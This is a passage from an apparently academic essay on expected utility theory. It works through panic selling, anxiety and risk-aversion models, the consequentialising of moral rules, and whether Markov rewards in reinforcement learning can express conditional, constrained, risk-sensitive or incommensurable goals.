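Elkind and colleagues tested whether selling paid by calculating what each portfolio would have earned if its owner had kept it. Someone who sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further loss of 17 per cent. Someone who stayed out for more than 34 months missed so much of the recovery that holding would have been better. People who sold after the crisis usually did worse than if they had held, because the market kept rising.

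A household could sell in terror and end up better off, or sell after careful thought and lose money, so we can't judge from its later returns whether it maximised expected utility. That depends on what the household believed and wanted when it sold.

We can't tell from the records either. "Panic" here means a pattern of trades, and a household that sold everything to buy a house would fit the definition. Elkind and colleagues say that their study does not address why people sold. Their neural network still identified 69.5 per cent of panic sales a month ahead and correctly ruled out 81.5 per cent of the other cases, using people's ages, occupations and past trades, along with recent market conditions. Panic sales are so rare that, at these rates, only about one in 200 of its warnings would be right. The network made these predictions without any assumption about what the households were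 trying to achieve.

### Four explanations of one sale

As we saw, a very cautious investor can sell in a falling market and still maximise expected utility, but constant caution doesn't explain why our investor sold shares he had been holding a month before. In Robert Merton's standard 1969 model of investing, a person whose beliefs and taste for risk stay the same keeps a fixed fraction of his wealth in shares. Suppose he has 50 in shares and 50 in cash, and the shares fall to 30. He now has 80 in total, so he buys 10 more in shares to get back to half. If he sells instead, either something has changed or he is making a mistake.

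To see what might have changed, suppose that all his wealth is in shares worth 100. He thinks they will rise by 20 per cent with probability 0.6 and fall by 15 per cent with probability 0.4. His utility is the natural logarithm of his wealth, so each further dollar matters less to him than the one before. The expected utility of holding is

0.6 ln 120 + 0.4 ln 85 ≈ 4.650 ≈ ln 104.5.

Holding is therefore worth as much to him as 104.5 for certain. Selling gives him 100, with a utility of 4.605, so he should hold. There are four ways to explain why he sells:

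| Explanation | Before | He sells if |
|---|---|---|
| His beliefs changed | Chance of a rise: 0.6 | The chance drops below about 0.47 |
| His taste for risk changed | Relative risk aversion: 1 | It exceeds about 4 |
| Fear is part of the outcome | Cost of worry: 0 | Worry costs more than about 0.044 |
| He failed to maximise | Holding is better | He sells although it is still better |

The figure for beliefs is the probability p at which p ln 1.2 + (1 − p) ln 0.85 equals zero.

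Relative risk aversion is the number γ in the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is wealth. The logarithm is the special case γ = 1. As γ rises, losses weigh more heavily against gains of the same size. At γ = 4, holding is worth only 100.05 to him, and if γ is slightly higher, he prefers to sell.

If the worry that comes with holding lowers his utility by more than the gap between 4.650 and 4.605, he does better by selling, even though his forecast and his attitude to money haven't changed. This is the case if he would give up a little over 4 per cent of his wealth to be rid of the worry.

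Any of these sales would look the same in the broker's records. In many other cases too, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choice. With many sales, however, we can at least reject the simplest explanation, in which neither changes. If an investor's beliefs about how prices move stay fixed and he cares only about the price he gets, he should choose a target price and sell the first time the stock reaches it. He would then never sell at a price lower than one he had already turned down.

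*Make hay while the sun shines* (Brettschneider, Burro and Henderson, 2020) tested this on the trades of American households between 1991 and 1996. Only 31.6 per cent of sales at a profit took place on the day of the stock's highest price since purchase. The test favours the theory, because it also counts anyone who sold on that day without having chosen a price in advance. Investors were most likely to sell a winning stock soon after its peak, and during that time they were more likely to sell the further it had fallen. Brettschneider and colleagues suggest that investors panicked and sold to avoid the greater regret they would feel if the price kept falling. But a sharp fall can also give investors new information about a company, so changed beliefs could produce the same pattern.

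### Worry as a cost of holding

Economists have formalised the idea that fear is part of the outcome. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to people who have feelings about an uncertain result before they learn it. A shareholder's outcome then includes both the money he eventually gets and the wait beforehand. How bad the wait is depends on the whole range of possible results, so he may have sleepless nights even if the price rises in the end.

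Caplin and Leahy show that such feelings can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose it is Friday and our investor knows that an announcement at noon on Monday will move his shares up by 20 per cent or down by 15 per cent, with the same probabilities as before. If he expects to be holding them at noon on Monday, worrying over the weekend will lower his utility by 0.06. Apart from the worry, holding gives him only 0.044 more utility than selling, so he is better off selling on Friday.

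He would like even better to spend the weekend calm, certain that he will sell on Monday morning, and then not sell. Once the weekend is over, holding is again worth 0.044 more than selling. He can see on Friday that he would change his mind, so promising himself to sell won't calm him. He has to sell at once or leave his broker an order that he can't cancel.

A different model makes anxiety a form of impatience. Rodosthenous and Zhang (2020), in *When to sell an asset amid anxiety about drawdowns*, consider an investor who must choose when to sell a single asset. A drawdown is the gap between the asset's current price and its highest price so far. The investor chooses the selling time that maximises the expected value of

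e^(−R) × (utility of the selling price),

where R = r × (time since the start) + q × (time spent in deep drawdown).

Here r is his ordinary discount rate and q is his rate of anxiety. A drawdown is deep if it exceeds a tolerance level that varies between investors. Suppose r is 4 per cent a year, q is 20 per cent a year, and he sells after a year in which the asset spent six months in deep drawdown. Then R is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, and he gives the utility of the sale a weight of 0.87, compared with 0.96 without anxiety. Every further month in deep drawdown makes a later sale less attractive.

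Rodosthenous and Zhang prove that an investor with little or no anxiety should wait for a high price and take his profit, however risk-averse he is. If his anxiety is severe, the best strategy can include a stop-loss, which means selling if the price falls to a set level. If he also has little tolerance for drawdowns, it can include a trailing stop, a selling price that rises whenever the asset reaches a new high. So someone who sells at 60 after a peak of 100 may be following his best strategy, while someone whose shares never went above 65 might hold at 60, because the best strategy in the model depends on the price's history as well as its present level.

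This proves what a certain kind of investor would do, but it isn't evidence that real sellers are like that. If we infer a man's anxiety from the fact that he sold, the explanation is as empty as the utility functions over histories in the second section. Andrew Caplin seems to have felt this danger. In his lecture slides *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (2011), he recalls that he began by adding psychological forces to economic models and "became obsessed with testability" along the way.

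We can test both models by holding their numbers fixed. The same q and tolerance have to fit all of a man's sales, so if he calmly held through a longer and deeper fall five years ago, the numbers that explain today's sale are wrong. We could also offer him, as an alternative to selling, a locked account that he can't look at for a year. He might accept if he is selling only to escape the dread of watching prices, but he would refuse if he expects them to fall further.

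### Selling because others are selling

An investor may also have good reason to sell in a crash just because he expects other people to sell, even if he feels no fear and has learned nothing new about the companies he owns.

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the classic model, which is of a bank, in 1983. In a simplified version, a hundred people have each deposited 1 dollar, and the bank has lent the money out for a long period. If everybody waits, each will receive 1.20 dollars. Anybody may withdraw 1 dollar today, but the bank can raise only 70 dollars today by selling its loans in a hurry. If you expect the others to wait, you should wait too, because 1.20 is more than 1. If you expect them all to withdraw, you should join the queue, because that gives you a 70 per cent chance of getting your dollar back, while waiting will leave you with nothing.

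Both situations are equilibria, meaning each person does the best they can given what the others do. In a bank run, every depositor maximises expected utility, and together they receive 70 dollars when they could have had 120.

Shares are different, because no queue forms for a fixed pot of money. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch showed in 2004 that a run can still happen if investors might be forced to sell at a bad moment. Suppose a run has begun and our investor can still get 90 for his shares. Once it is over, the price will be 60 for some time before it recovers to 100. There is a chance s that he will need cash in the meantime, perhaps because a lender wants its money back. If he holds, he can expect

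100(1 − s) + 60s = 100 − 40s,

which is less than 90 if s is greater than ¼. He should then sell now, even if he is indifferent to risk and certain that the price will recover. By selling, he helps to push the price down to 60.

This explanation belongs with those based on belief, since it depends on what he believes about other sellers. If it is right, a guarantee that the others won't sell, or that he will be paid whatever they do, should stop him from selling. Deposit insurance works this way in Diamond and Dybvig's model. A man who sells to escape his own dread may keep selling despite such a guarantee, unless it also calms him.

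### Does fear change the taste for risk?

So far fear has appeared only as something unpleasant that the investor wants to avoid. It may also affect how he decides. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) separates the emotions people expect to feel later, such as regret, from the fear or dread they feel while deciding. Theories of choice had mostly dealt with expected emotions. If our investor sells because he expects to regret holding, that regret is an outcome he wants to avoid, like the regret some theorists attribute to people in Allais's choices. But if he sells because he is frightened now, the fear may have changed his forecast or his taste for risk without being something he is trying to avoid.

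Surveys of a large Italian bank's clients provide evidence that a crash changes people's taste for risk. The bank surveyed its clients in the summer of 2007, and Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales had 666 of them interviewed again in June 2009 for *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2017). The clients had to imagine two doors, one hiding 10,000 euros and the other nothing. They could choose a door or take a known sum instead. The median client would settle for 4,000 euros in 2007 and for 1,500 in 2009. The share who wanted investments with low returns and no risk rose from 16 to 43 per cent.

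The chance of finding the money was one half in both years, so gloomier views about the stock market can't explain the change. Dread of waiting can't easily explain it either, because clients would learn the result as soon as they opened the door. But the money was imaginary, and some clients seem to have found the question confusing.

Guiso and colleagues checked several other explanations. If clients had become more cautious because they were poorer, the 295 without financial losses should not have changed, but they changed as much as everybody else. If the cause had been worry about their jobs, retired people and government employees should have changed less, but they didn't.

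Changed beliefs are harder to rule out. The clients' average forecast for the stock market's return over the next year fell from 7.3 to 4.5 per cent. The clients whose forecasts fell furthest were not noticeably more likely to become more averse to risk, which counts against changed beliefs as the main cause. But 27 per cent of those who gave a forecast in 2007 refused to give one in 2009, and they may have been the most uncertain.

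Whether the change in taste caused sales is also less clear. In the months after Lehman's failure, clients who had become more cautious about investments sold an average of 5.2 per cent of their risky assets a month, against 2.1 per cent for the rest. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Guiso and colleagues divided the clients by their answers about the doors, the difference was weaker still.

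Guiso and colleagues estimate that the median client's risk aversion rose by a factor of 3.5. If our investor's γ rises from 1 to 3.5, holding is still worth about 100.8, so he holds. But he now sells if he thinks the chance of a rise is below 0.58, whereas before it had to fall below 0.47. A drop in his confidence from 0.60 to 0.57 is now enough to make him sell, though it would not have been when γ was 1. A real sale may well result from a similar combination of changes in beliefs and tastes, so it would be wrong to insist that only one of them explains it.

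To find out whether fear could produce such a large change, Guiso and colleagues ran an experiment with 249 students at Northwestern University. About half of them first watched a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. The scene didn't reduce anyone's wealth and contained no news about the economy, yet students who had watched it would give up 27 per cent more to avoid the gamble with the doors. Among students who disliked horror films, the amount rose from 2,124 to 3,256 dollars, while among the others it hardly changed. Guiso and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove that fear changed the bank's clients. The result does make fear a plausible cause, because a scene that did little except frighten people had an effect of similar size.

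Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, used a threat closer to the one an investor faces. They had financial professionals think about either a stock market boom or a crash. Those who thought about a crash were more fearful and took fewer risks, although they hadn't lost any money.

Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, tried the same idea on students and found no effect on how much they invested. This wasn't a strict replication, because the participants were a different kind of people. The students also showed no systematic emotional reaction, so the imagined crash may not have frightened them. That wouldn't fully explain the result, because some students were more afraid than others and still invested no differently.

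A study of real investors also conflicts with the Italian one. Martin Weber, Elke Weber and Alen Nosić surveyed clients of an online broker in England between September 2008 and June 2009. These investors took less risk as the crisis went on, but their measured attitudes to risk stayed the same. Guiso and colleagues point out that the English survey began when the crisis was already under way, so its first answers may have come from people who were already frightened. This is reasonable, but it remains a guess because nobody asked those investors the same questions in 2007. There is fairly good evidence that fear can make some people more cautious, but it is still unknown how much of the selling in a crash this effect accounts for.

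### When is a sale a failure?

In all the explanations so far, the investor is still maximising something. Elkind and colleagues mention another possibility, that frightened investors sell even though they know it isn't in their interest. George Loewenstein argued in 1996 that strong fear, pain or hunger can make people act against what they see as their own interest, and that calm people underestimate how much such states will affect them.

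Regret is the most obvious sign of such a failure, but it usually doesn't prove one. A man who sells at 60 and sees the price rise to 90 will regret selling, just as he would regret losing a good bet. His regret is stronger evidence if he knew when he sold that he would feel it whatever the price did next. Even then, he might have thought an evening's peace was worth the regret.

A stronger sign is that he reverses the sale once he is calm. Suppose he sells at 100 in the afternoon and buys back at 100 the next morning, with no news in between and a fee of 1 for each trade. If he does this ten times, he has the same shares but is 20 poorer, like the victim of a money pump. His only defence is that each night's relief was worth the 2 he paid in fees. Elkind and colleagues found that about a fifth of panic-selling households did it more than once. But most of them stayed out of the market for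 weeks or months, long enough to find good reasons to change their beliefs.

He might also pay to restrict his own later choices, for example by telling his adviser to ignore any order to sell during a crash. Our investor with the bad weekend also wanted to restrict his choices, and he was maximising expected utility all along, so wanting a restriction doesn't prove that a person expects to act irrationally. It matters which choice he rules out. That investor wanted an order to sell that he couldn't cancel, because he knew he would prefer to hold once the worry was behind him. The man who instructs his adviser wants to be unable to sell. If he foresaw the worry of a crash and gave it its full weight, he would have no reason to stop himself from escaping it.

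So when he is calm, he either gives his future fear less weight or underestimates how bad it will be. If Loewenstein is right about calm people, such underestimates will be common. If the seller did underestimate his fear, the mistake may lie in his January promise to hold through any fall, and selling in March may be a sensible response to that fear.

A defender of utility can reply, as in the second section, that the man's preferences changed between January and March. This reply is informative only if she also says how and when they changed. Suppose she claims that his γ is 1 when he is calm and 5 when he is frightened, and that we can tell when he is frightened without looking at his trades, for instance from his pulse. Her claim could then be shown to be false, because it implies that he would refuse a good gamble after a horror film and hold his shares through any fall that left his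 pulse steady.

Even this version of the reply doesn't settle whether the sale was a failure. Suppose the man wants to hold in January, in April and on every quiet evening in March, while each wish to sell lasts twenty minutes. The four axioms don't rank one set of preferences above another, so they can't support the judgement, natural as it seems, that he really wants to hold and that fear made him act against that wish. Somebody who calls the sale a failure needs a further principle, such as that a person's aims are the ones he accepts when he is calm and well informed. Many people would agree with that principle, but a critic could still ask why the calm man's preferences should override those of the frightened man, who is the one suffering.

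Even without any such principle, a sale would be a failure if the man believed, as he pressed the button, that holding was better for everything he cared about, including his peace of mind, and he was able to hold. We couldn't appeal to a second set of preferences to explain the sale, because even the ones he had at that moment would favour holding. Such a sale is impossible on the behavioural reading but possible on the psychological one, though the only direct evidence for it would be what he told us at the time, and he might be wrong about himself.

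## Can rules and conditional aims be written as something to maximise?

Elster's man under a code of honour acts on a rule, and many people do the same in less violent situations. Abe has promised to help a friend move house, and he goes even though he could do more good elsewhere that day. A person who never lies need not be trying to bring about any particular state of the world. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people often take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. A person selling a house might accept the first offer above 300,000 dollars, although a higher one could come next week.

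Sen's idea of commitment, which *Rational Fools* contrasts with sympathy, covers some of these cases. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, you act from sympathy and gain something yourself. If hearing about it leaves you no worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Sen also tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The reply would be fair if the first boy had wanted his friend to have the large apple, but his anger suggests that he would have taken the small one only out of good manners.

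We can easily recast Simon's seller as a maximiser by giving any sale above 300,000 dollars a utility of 1 and every other outcome a utility of 0. Accepting the first such offer then maximises expected utility, because a higher one would add nothing and might never come. Abe's case is harder because helping his friend is itself keeping the promise, rather than a means to keeping it.

### Ranking outcomes for each agent

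Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialise" a rival moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism gives the same verdicts as the rival. The method, which Dreier described in 1993, is to count any feature of an act that is relevant under the theory as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise makes an outcome worse. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this works for any plausible theory.

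The simplest approach, which is to treat every broken promise as equally bad, fails in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, even though that leaves two broken promises instead of one. Consequentialisers therefore give each agent a separate ranking. On Abe's, a promise that he breaks might count as −3 and a promise that somebody else breaks as −1. Keeping his promise then scores −2 and breaking it −3. Bert's ranking gives the extra weight to Bert's promises, so Bert would rather Abe broke his promise.

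Rankings can also change over time. Some people think Abe shouldn't break a promise today even to avoid breaking two of his own later, and we can reproduce this by giving extra weight to a promise when it is due. But then no single ranking holds for the whole week. On Monday, when nothing is due yet, Abe would rather break one promise on Friday than two on Sunday. On Friday he would rather keep that promise, even if it means breaking the two on Sunday. Like the investor with the bad weekend, he could have reason on Monday to commit himself in advance, in his case to breaking Friday's promise.

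Robert Nozick complained in 1974 that such devices are gimmicky. The ranking seems to have no basis except the verdicts it is meant to produce, much like a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did. A Kantian who thinks that right acts are those that respect humanity could use the same method in reverse, agreeing with every utilitarian verdict by adding that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure.

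How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. An artificial ranking would suit Seth Lazar, who wants a tool for handling uncertainty. A rule against killing the innocent doesn't settle what to do about a man who is 95 per cent likely to be guilty. Once we assign a number to killing an innocent person, we can use decision theory to weigh a 5 per cent chance of it. An artificial ranking would also suit Dreier, who thinks that a rule and the matching ranking differ no more than Celsius and Fahrenheit.

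Portmore has to show more than this, because he thinks consequentialism explains why acts are right. The best defence of his position is that people are specially responsible for their own acts, which gives Abe a reason, independent of any ranking, to care more about his own promises. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) goes further, arguing that prohibitions fit a consequentialist framework better than they fit the usual one.

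Even a ranking with independent support might misdescribe why people follow rules. Suppose gangsters will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth, and you refuse. Christopher Howard objects that, on the recast theory, you refuse because you would rather not be a killer, which sounds like concern for your own moral record. The more natural reason is the value of the person you would have killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies for the consequentialisers that your preference could itself come from respect for that person. It could, but someone might also refuse out of respect without consulting any preference between outcomes, and the recast theory would then be false of her on the psychological reading. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, whether we should consequentialise a theory matters more than whether we can.

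### Moral theories that resist

Some theories can't be recast even in their verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, models a moral theory as a list of which options are right for each agent in each possible choice, where the options are whole possible worlds. He counts a theory as consequentialist if the right options are always those at the top of exactly one ranking of worlds, which must be complete and transitive. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

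- Agent neutrality: which options are right doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

A theory with such a ranking satisfies all three conditions. For the other direction, Brown ranks x at least as high as y if x is right when x and y are the only options. This ranking is complete because every pair contains a right option. Suppose it were not transitive, so that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, but x is wrong when the only alternative is z. When all three options are available, dominance makes x wrong because z is available. If y were right, dominance would also make x wrong against y alone, which it isn't. So y is wrong, and by the same reasoning so is z. No option is right, so the theory contains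 a dilemma, contrary to assumption.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality, since he and Bert ought to choose differently between the same two worlds. Brown considers giving each person a separate ranking but rejects it, because a combined ranking for everybody would have to compare an outcome from Abe's point of view with one from Bert's. No one ever faces that choice, so we could reverse the comparison without changing any verdict, and more than one ranking would fit. Howard disputes this in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that a single scale of value for everyone is consistent with rules like Abe's. Brown's objection matters to whether there is one thing, the good, that everybody should maximise, but it has little force against the claim that Abe is maximising something, because each agent has a separate utility function anyway.

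Dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. If it is always wrong to break a promise, a man who has promised to be in two places at once can't avoid acting wrongly. But any ranking of finitely many options has at least one at the top, which a maximiser can choose without acting wrongly. Martin Peterson lets the ranking run in a circle, so that every option has another above it, but no utility function can represent a circle. Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas aren't plausible, so it doesn't matter if they can't be recast. But as *going algorithmic* points out, if too many theories count as implausible, the claim that every plausible theory can be recast becomes uninteresting.

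The third condition rules out one kind of satisficing. Brown imagines a utilitarian who accepts any option with at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best one available:

| Well-being of the three options | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 100 and 80 |

In the first choice 100 is right and 80 is wrong, so by dominance 80 should never be right when 100 is available. Yet in the second choice 80 is right even though 100 is available. The house seller avoids this problem because his standard is a fixed sum. If the standard moves with the best available option, the satisficer's choices depend on the menu, like those of Sen's polite guest. We could redescribe the satisficer's options as we did the guest's, for instance as "80 when nothing above 100 was on offer", but we would again risk being able to explain any choice.

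### The reward hypothesis

AI researchers have asked a version of this question about rewards in reinforcement learning, and their version is precise enough to settle by proof. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true. If preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises u. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. So the hypothesis holds for any goal that satisfies the axioms, but only if the reward is allowed to depend on everything that has happened so far, and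 computing such a reward can require a complete memory.

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a possible first step, and let A and B be two ways for things to continue. The axiom requires that for each t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, whatever A and B are, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

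- t then A, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)); otherwise B without t
- t then B, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)); otherwise A without t

In terms of utility, this amounts to

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier event may therefore shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ give u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every continuation h.

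Revenge violates the fifth axiom. Let A be the woman ruining her partner and B her leaving him alone. She prefers A if he first cheats her, and B if he first deals honestly with her. Under the axiom, the difference in utility between A and B after either first step is a non-negative multiple of u(A) − u(B), so it can't be positive after one and negative after the other.

### Punishing only those who did harm

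We can prove the same thing directly, without axioms. Suppose a program deals with one partner, who first either cheats or plays fair. The program then enters a state called "facing the partner", which doesn't record what he did. In that state it can punish him or leave him alone, and then the episode ends.

Let P be the reward for punishing in that state, L the reward for leaving him alone, and d the discount on the second step, which is greater than 0. If the partner cheated, the program has already received some reward c. We want punishing to score higher, so

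c + dP > c + dL, and therefore P > L.

If he played fair, it has received some other reward f, and we want leaving him alone to score higher:

f + dL > f + dP, and therefore L > P.

No numbers satisfy both conditions. Changing c or f doesn't help, because they cancel. Adding later rounds doesn't help either, because under a Markov reward the best total still to come after each action depends only on the current state and that action. We can at most set P equal to L, but then a program that punishes only honest partners scores as well as one that punishes only cheats.

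Now let the state record whether he cheated. The contradiction disappears, because there are four rewards to set instead of two:

| State | Punish | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facing a partner who cheated | 1 | 0 |
| Facing a partner who played fair | 0 | 1 |

This is redescription again, applied to states instead of outcomes. Here it adds only one bit of memory, but each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. A program that has to remember which of ten past partners cheated needs 1,024 versions of every state it had before. If we store the whole history, with two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, there are about a billion billion possible histories after thirty steps. The program will almost never see the same history twice, so it can't learn from experience which action to take after each one unless it can tell which histories are alike. And if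 a reward can depend on the whole history, we can write one to reward any policy, as the construction in the second section does.

The agent also needs access to the record itself. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer who gives out the rewards to see more than the agent does. Suppose the designer knows who cheated and rewards the program according to the table, but the program can't tell the partners apart. If 30 per cent of them cheat, punishing brings an average reward of 0.3 and leaving them alone brings 0.7. A program that maximises its reward will therefore never punish anybody, even though the rewards express the aim correctly.

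### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

Other goals raise the same problem as revenge. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer who wants a reward function that will lead a learning agent to perform a particular task. In one example, the task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, and the state is the agent's position. Any of the four directions will do. But no Markov reward makes the four policies of always going north, south, east or west better than all others, because whether a step east is right depends on the agent's earlier steps, which the reward can't take into account. Adding the agent's last move to the state would solve the problem.

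In another example, Bob must choose one action in one state and the other action in the other state, and Alice doesn't care which way round. Picture two rooms that he visits in turn whatever he does, each with a red and a blue button. Write V(red, blue) for his total reward if he always presses red in the first room and blue in the second. Each room contributes separately to the total, so

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue).

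If both policies on the left earn the highest possible total, those on the right must too. A record of the last button he pressed would be enough here as well.

In a third example, Alice cares what Bob would do in a room he never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce the same histories, so every reward function gives them the same score, even one that takes the whole history into account. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that a goal ranks policies only by the histories they produce.

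Abel and colleagues also give a way to check whether a Markov reward exists for a given task. In a fixed environment, a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each reward's weight is how often the policy leads the agent to collect it, with later occasions counting for less. Alice's demand that the acceptable policies tie with one another and beat the rest is then a list of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can efficiently solve or show to be unsolvable. The researchers ran this test on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward existed for some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

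They also prove that a reward function may exist for a task in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will be working in before she can write his rewards.

These results depend on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, point out that a Markov reward can always express a task defined as a single policy that picks a definite action in each state. Shah's scoring from the second section, which gives a point for each step that follows the policy, is such a reward. Skalse and Abate call the problem trivial on this definition and mostly use a stricter one, in which a task is a ranking of all policies. They do so because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so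 the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

### Averages, worst cases and possibilities

Skalse and Abate study agents with several rewards at once. For example, a delivery robot might serve two households and aim to do as well as possible by the one it serves worse. If it spends the day on one household, that household gets a reward of 10 and the other gets 0. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, each has an expected reward of 5. The worse-off household's expected reward is therefore 5 with the coin toss and 0 with either household chosen for certain. But under any single reward function, the coin toss's expected total is the average of the totals for the two certain choices, so it can't be higher than both.

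If any single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, some weighted sum of those rewards does too. So a single Markov reward can express an aim based on several rewards only if the aim trades them off at a fixed rate. Apart from a few degenerate cases, the robot's aim can't be expressed this way. Nor can ranking policies by how many targets they meet, or maximising one reward as long as another reaches a set level.

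The last of these is a common way to write safety requirements. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can, provided that its cars are on average no more than 10 minutes late:

| Plan | Earnings | Average lateness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 0 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 15 | 2.5 |
| B or C, by coin toss | 20 | 7.5 |

The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But if it mixes each with C, both mixtures are within the limit, and it prefers the one with B because it earns more. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that aims with such limits can also violate continuity. Recording the past would not help, because the limit applies to all the trips that might happen, not just the one that does. We could make "a trip under a plan that averages 15 minutes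 late" a separate outcome, as we did with disappointment in Allais's case, but the reward for a trip would then depend on what the taxi does in other possible histories. It is simpler to keep earnings and lateness separate and use a different rule to rank plans.

A Markov reward can express aversion to risk in some cases but not others. Suppose a program values its total winnings at their square root, and has to choose between 5 for certain and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has won nothing so far, the certain 5 is better, by 2.24 to 1.66. If it already has 100, the gamble is slightly better, by 10.27 to 10.25. The right choice depends on past winnings, so a Markov reward can express this kind of caution only if the state includes the running total.

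A penalty on variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is harder to write as something to maximise. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1. Suppose the first number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent's score is its average total minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Taking the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, with no variance, so it scores 1. If the state records the first number, an ordinary reward can lead the agent to take the opposite. But the score also ranks a one-in-four chance of winning 1 below winning nothing for certain, because 0.25 − 0.56 is negative. No utility function over winnings that ranks 1 above 0 can produce that ranking.

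Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, in which the agent's score depends partly on what it could have done. Their example is the instruction always to be able to return to the starting point. If two robots walk down identical corridors without turning back, and a door locks behind one of them, only the other has obeyed, even though both made the same movements. A designer who knows which doors lock can penalise walking through them, but the same instruction would need different penalties in a building with different locks. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward typically can't express modal tasks.

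*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 other ways to specify what an agent should do, based on which rankings of policies each can produce. One is the reward machine, which adds a small memory with a fixed number of settings, such as "cheated" and "not cheated", and uses different rewards in each. Another, linear temporal logic, states the task as a sentence about the whole history, using words like "always", "eventually" and "until", and ranks policies by how likely they are to make that sentence true. A third ranks policies by their average reward per step in the long run. Each of these three can express a task that neither of the others can.

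The most expressive methods in the comparison can express every goal that the weaker ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical training method can optimise all the goals they express. They also point out that many systems for learning a reward from human judgements are built on the assumption that a Markov reward will be enough. If the person's aim is conditional, like revenge, or sets a limit on an average, such a system may be unable to represent it, however many judgements it collects.

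### Priorities and values that can't share a scale

Some aims can't be represented by a single number, even if we give up adding rewards and taking averages. One is a strict ban on lying, for a person who can't always be sure whether what she says is true. If a lie has a utility of minus one million, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. To keep the ban absolute, she has to compare her options first by the chance of lying and consider the benefits only if the chances are equal, which is how Dreier's recipe handles absolute prohibitions. She will then give up any benefit to avoid even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of lying. Like the man who would sacrifice everything for his family's honour, she violates the continuity axiom.

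If chances and benefits can take any value in a range, no assignment of numbers to her options reproduces this ranking. The options that share a chance of lying but differ in benefit would have to occupy an interval of the number line, and the intervals for different chances couldn't overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible chances. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions. (If she has only a finite list of options, a large enough penalty will produce the right order, but whoever sets it has to know the list.) Melvin Hausner dealt with such preferences in 1953 by dropping continuity and using several utilities instead of one.

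Other values may have no order of priority at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this to the reward hypothesis and concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable values. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example. Suppose a judge can't rank a just sentence against a merciful one. If she found them equally good, making the merciful sentence slightly more merciful would make it better than the just one, but she may still be unable to rank the two. Numerical scores can't represent this, because if neither sentence scores higher, they must score the same, and any improvement to one then makes it score higher. An engineer who writes a reward function for a sentencing program has to set an exchange rate between justice and mercy, even if the judge whose decisions the program is meant to copy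 has none.

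## Can an observer tell from behaviour what an agent is maximising?

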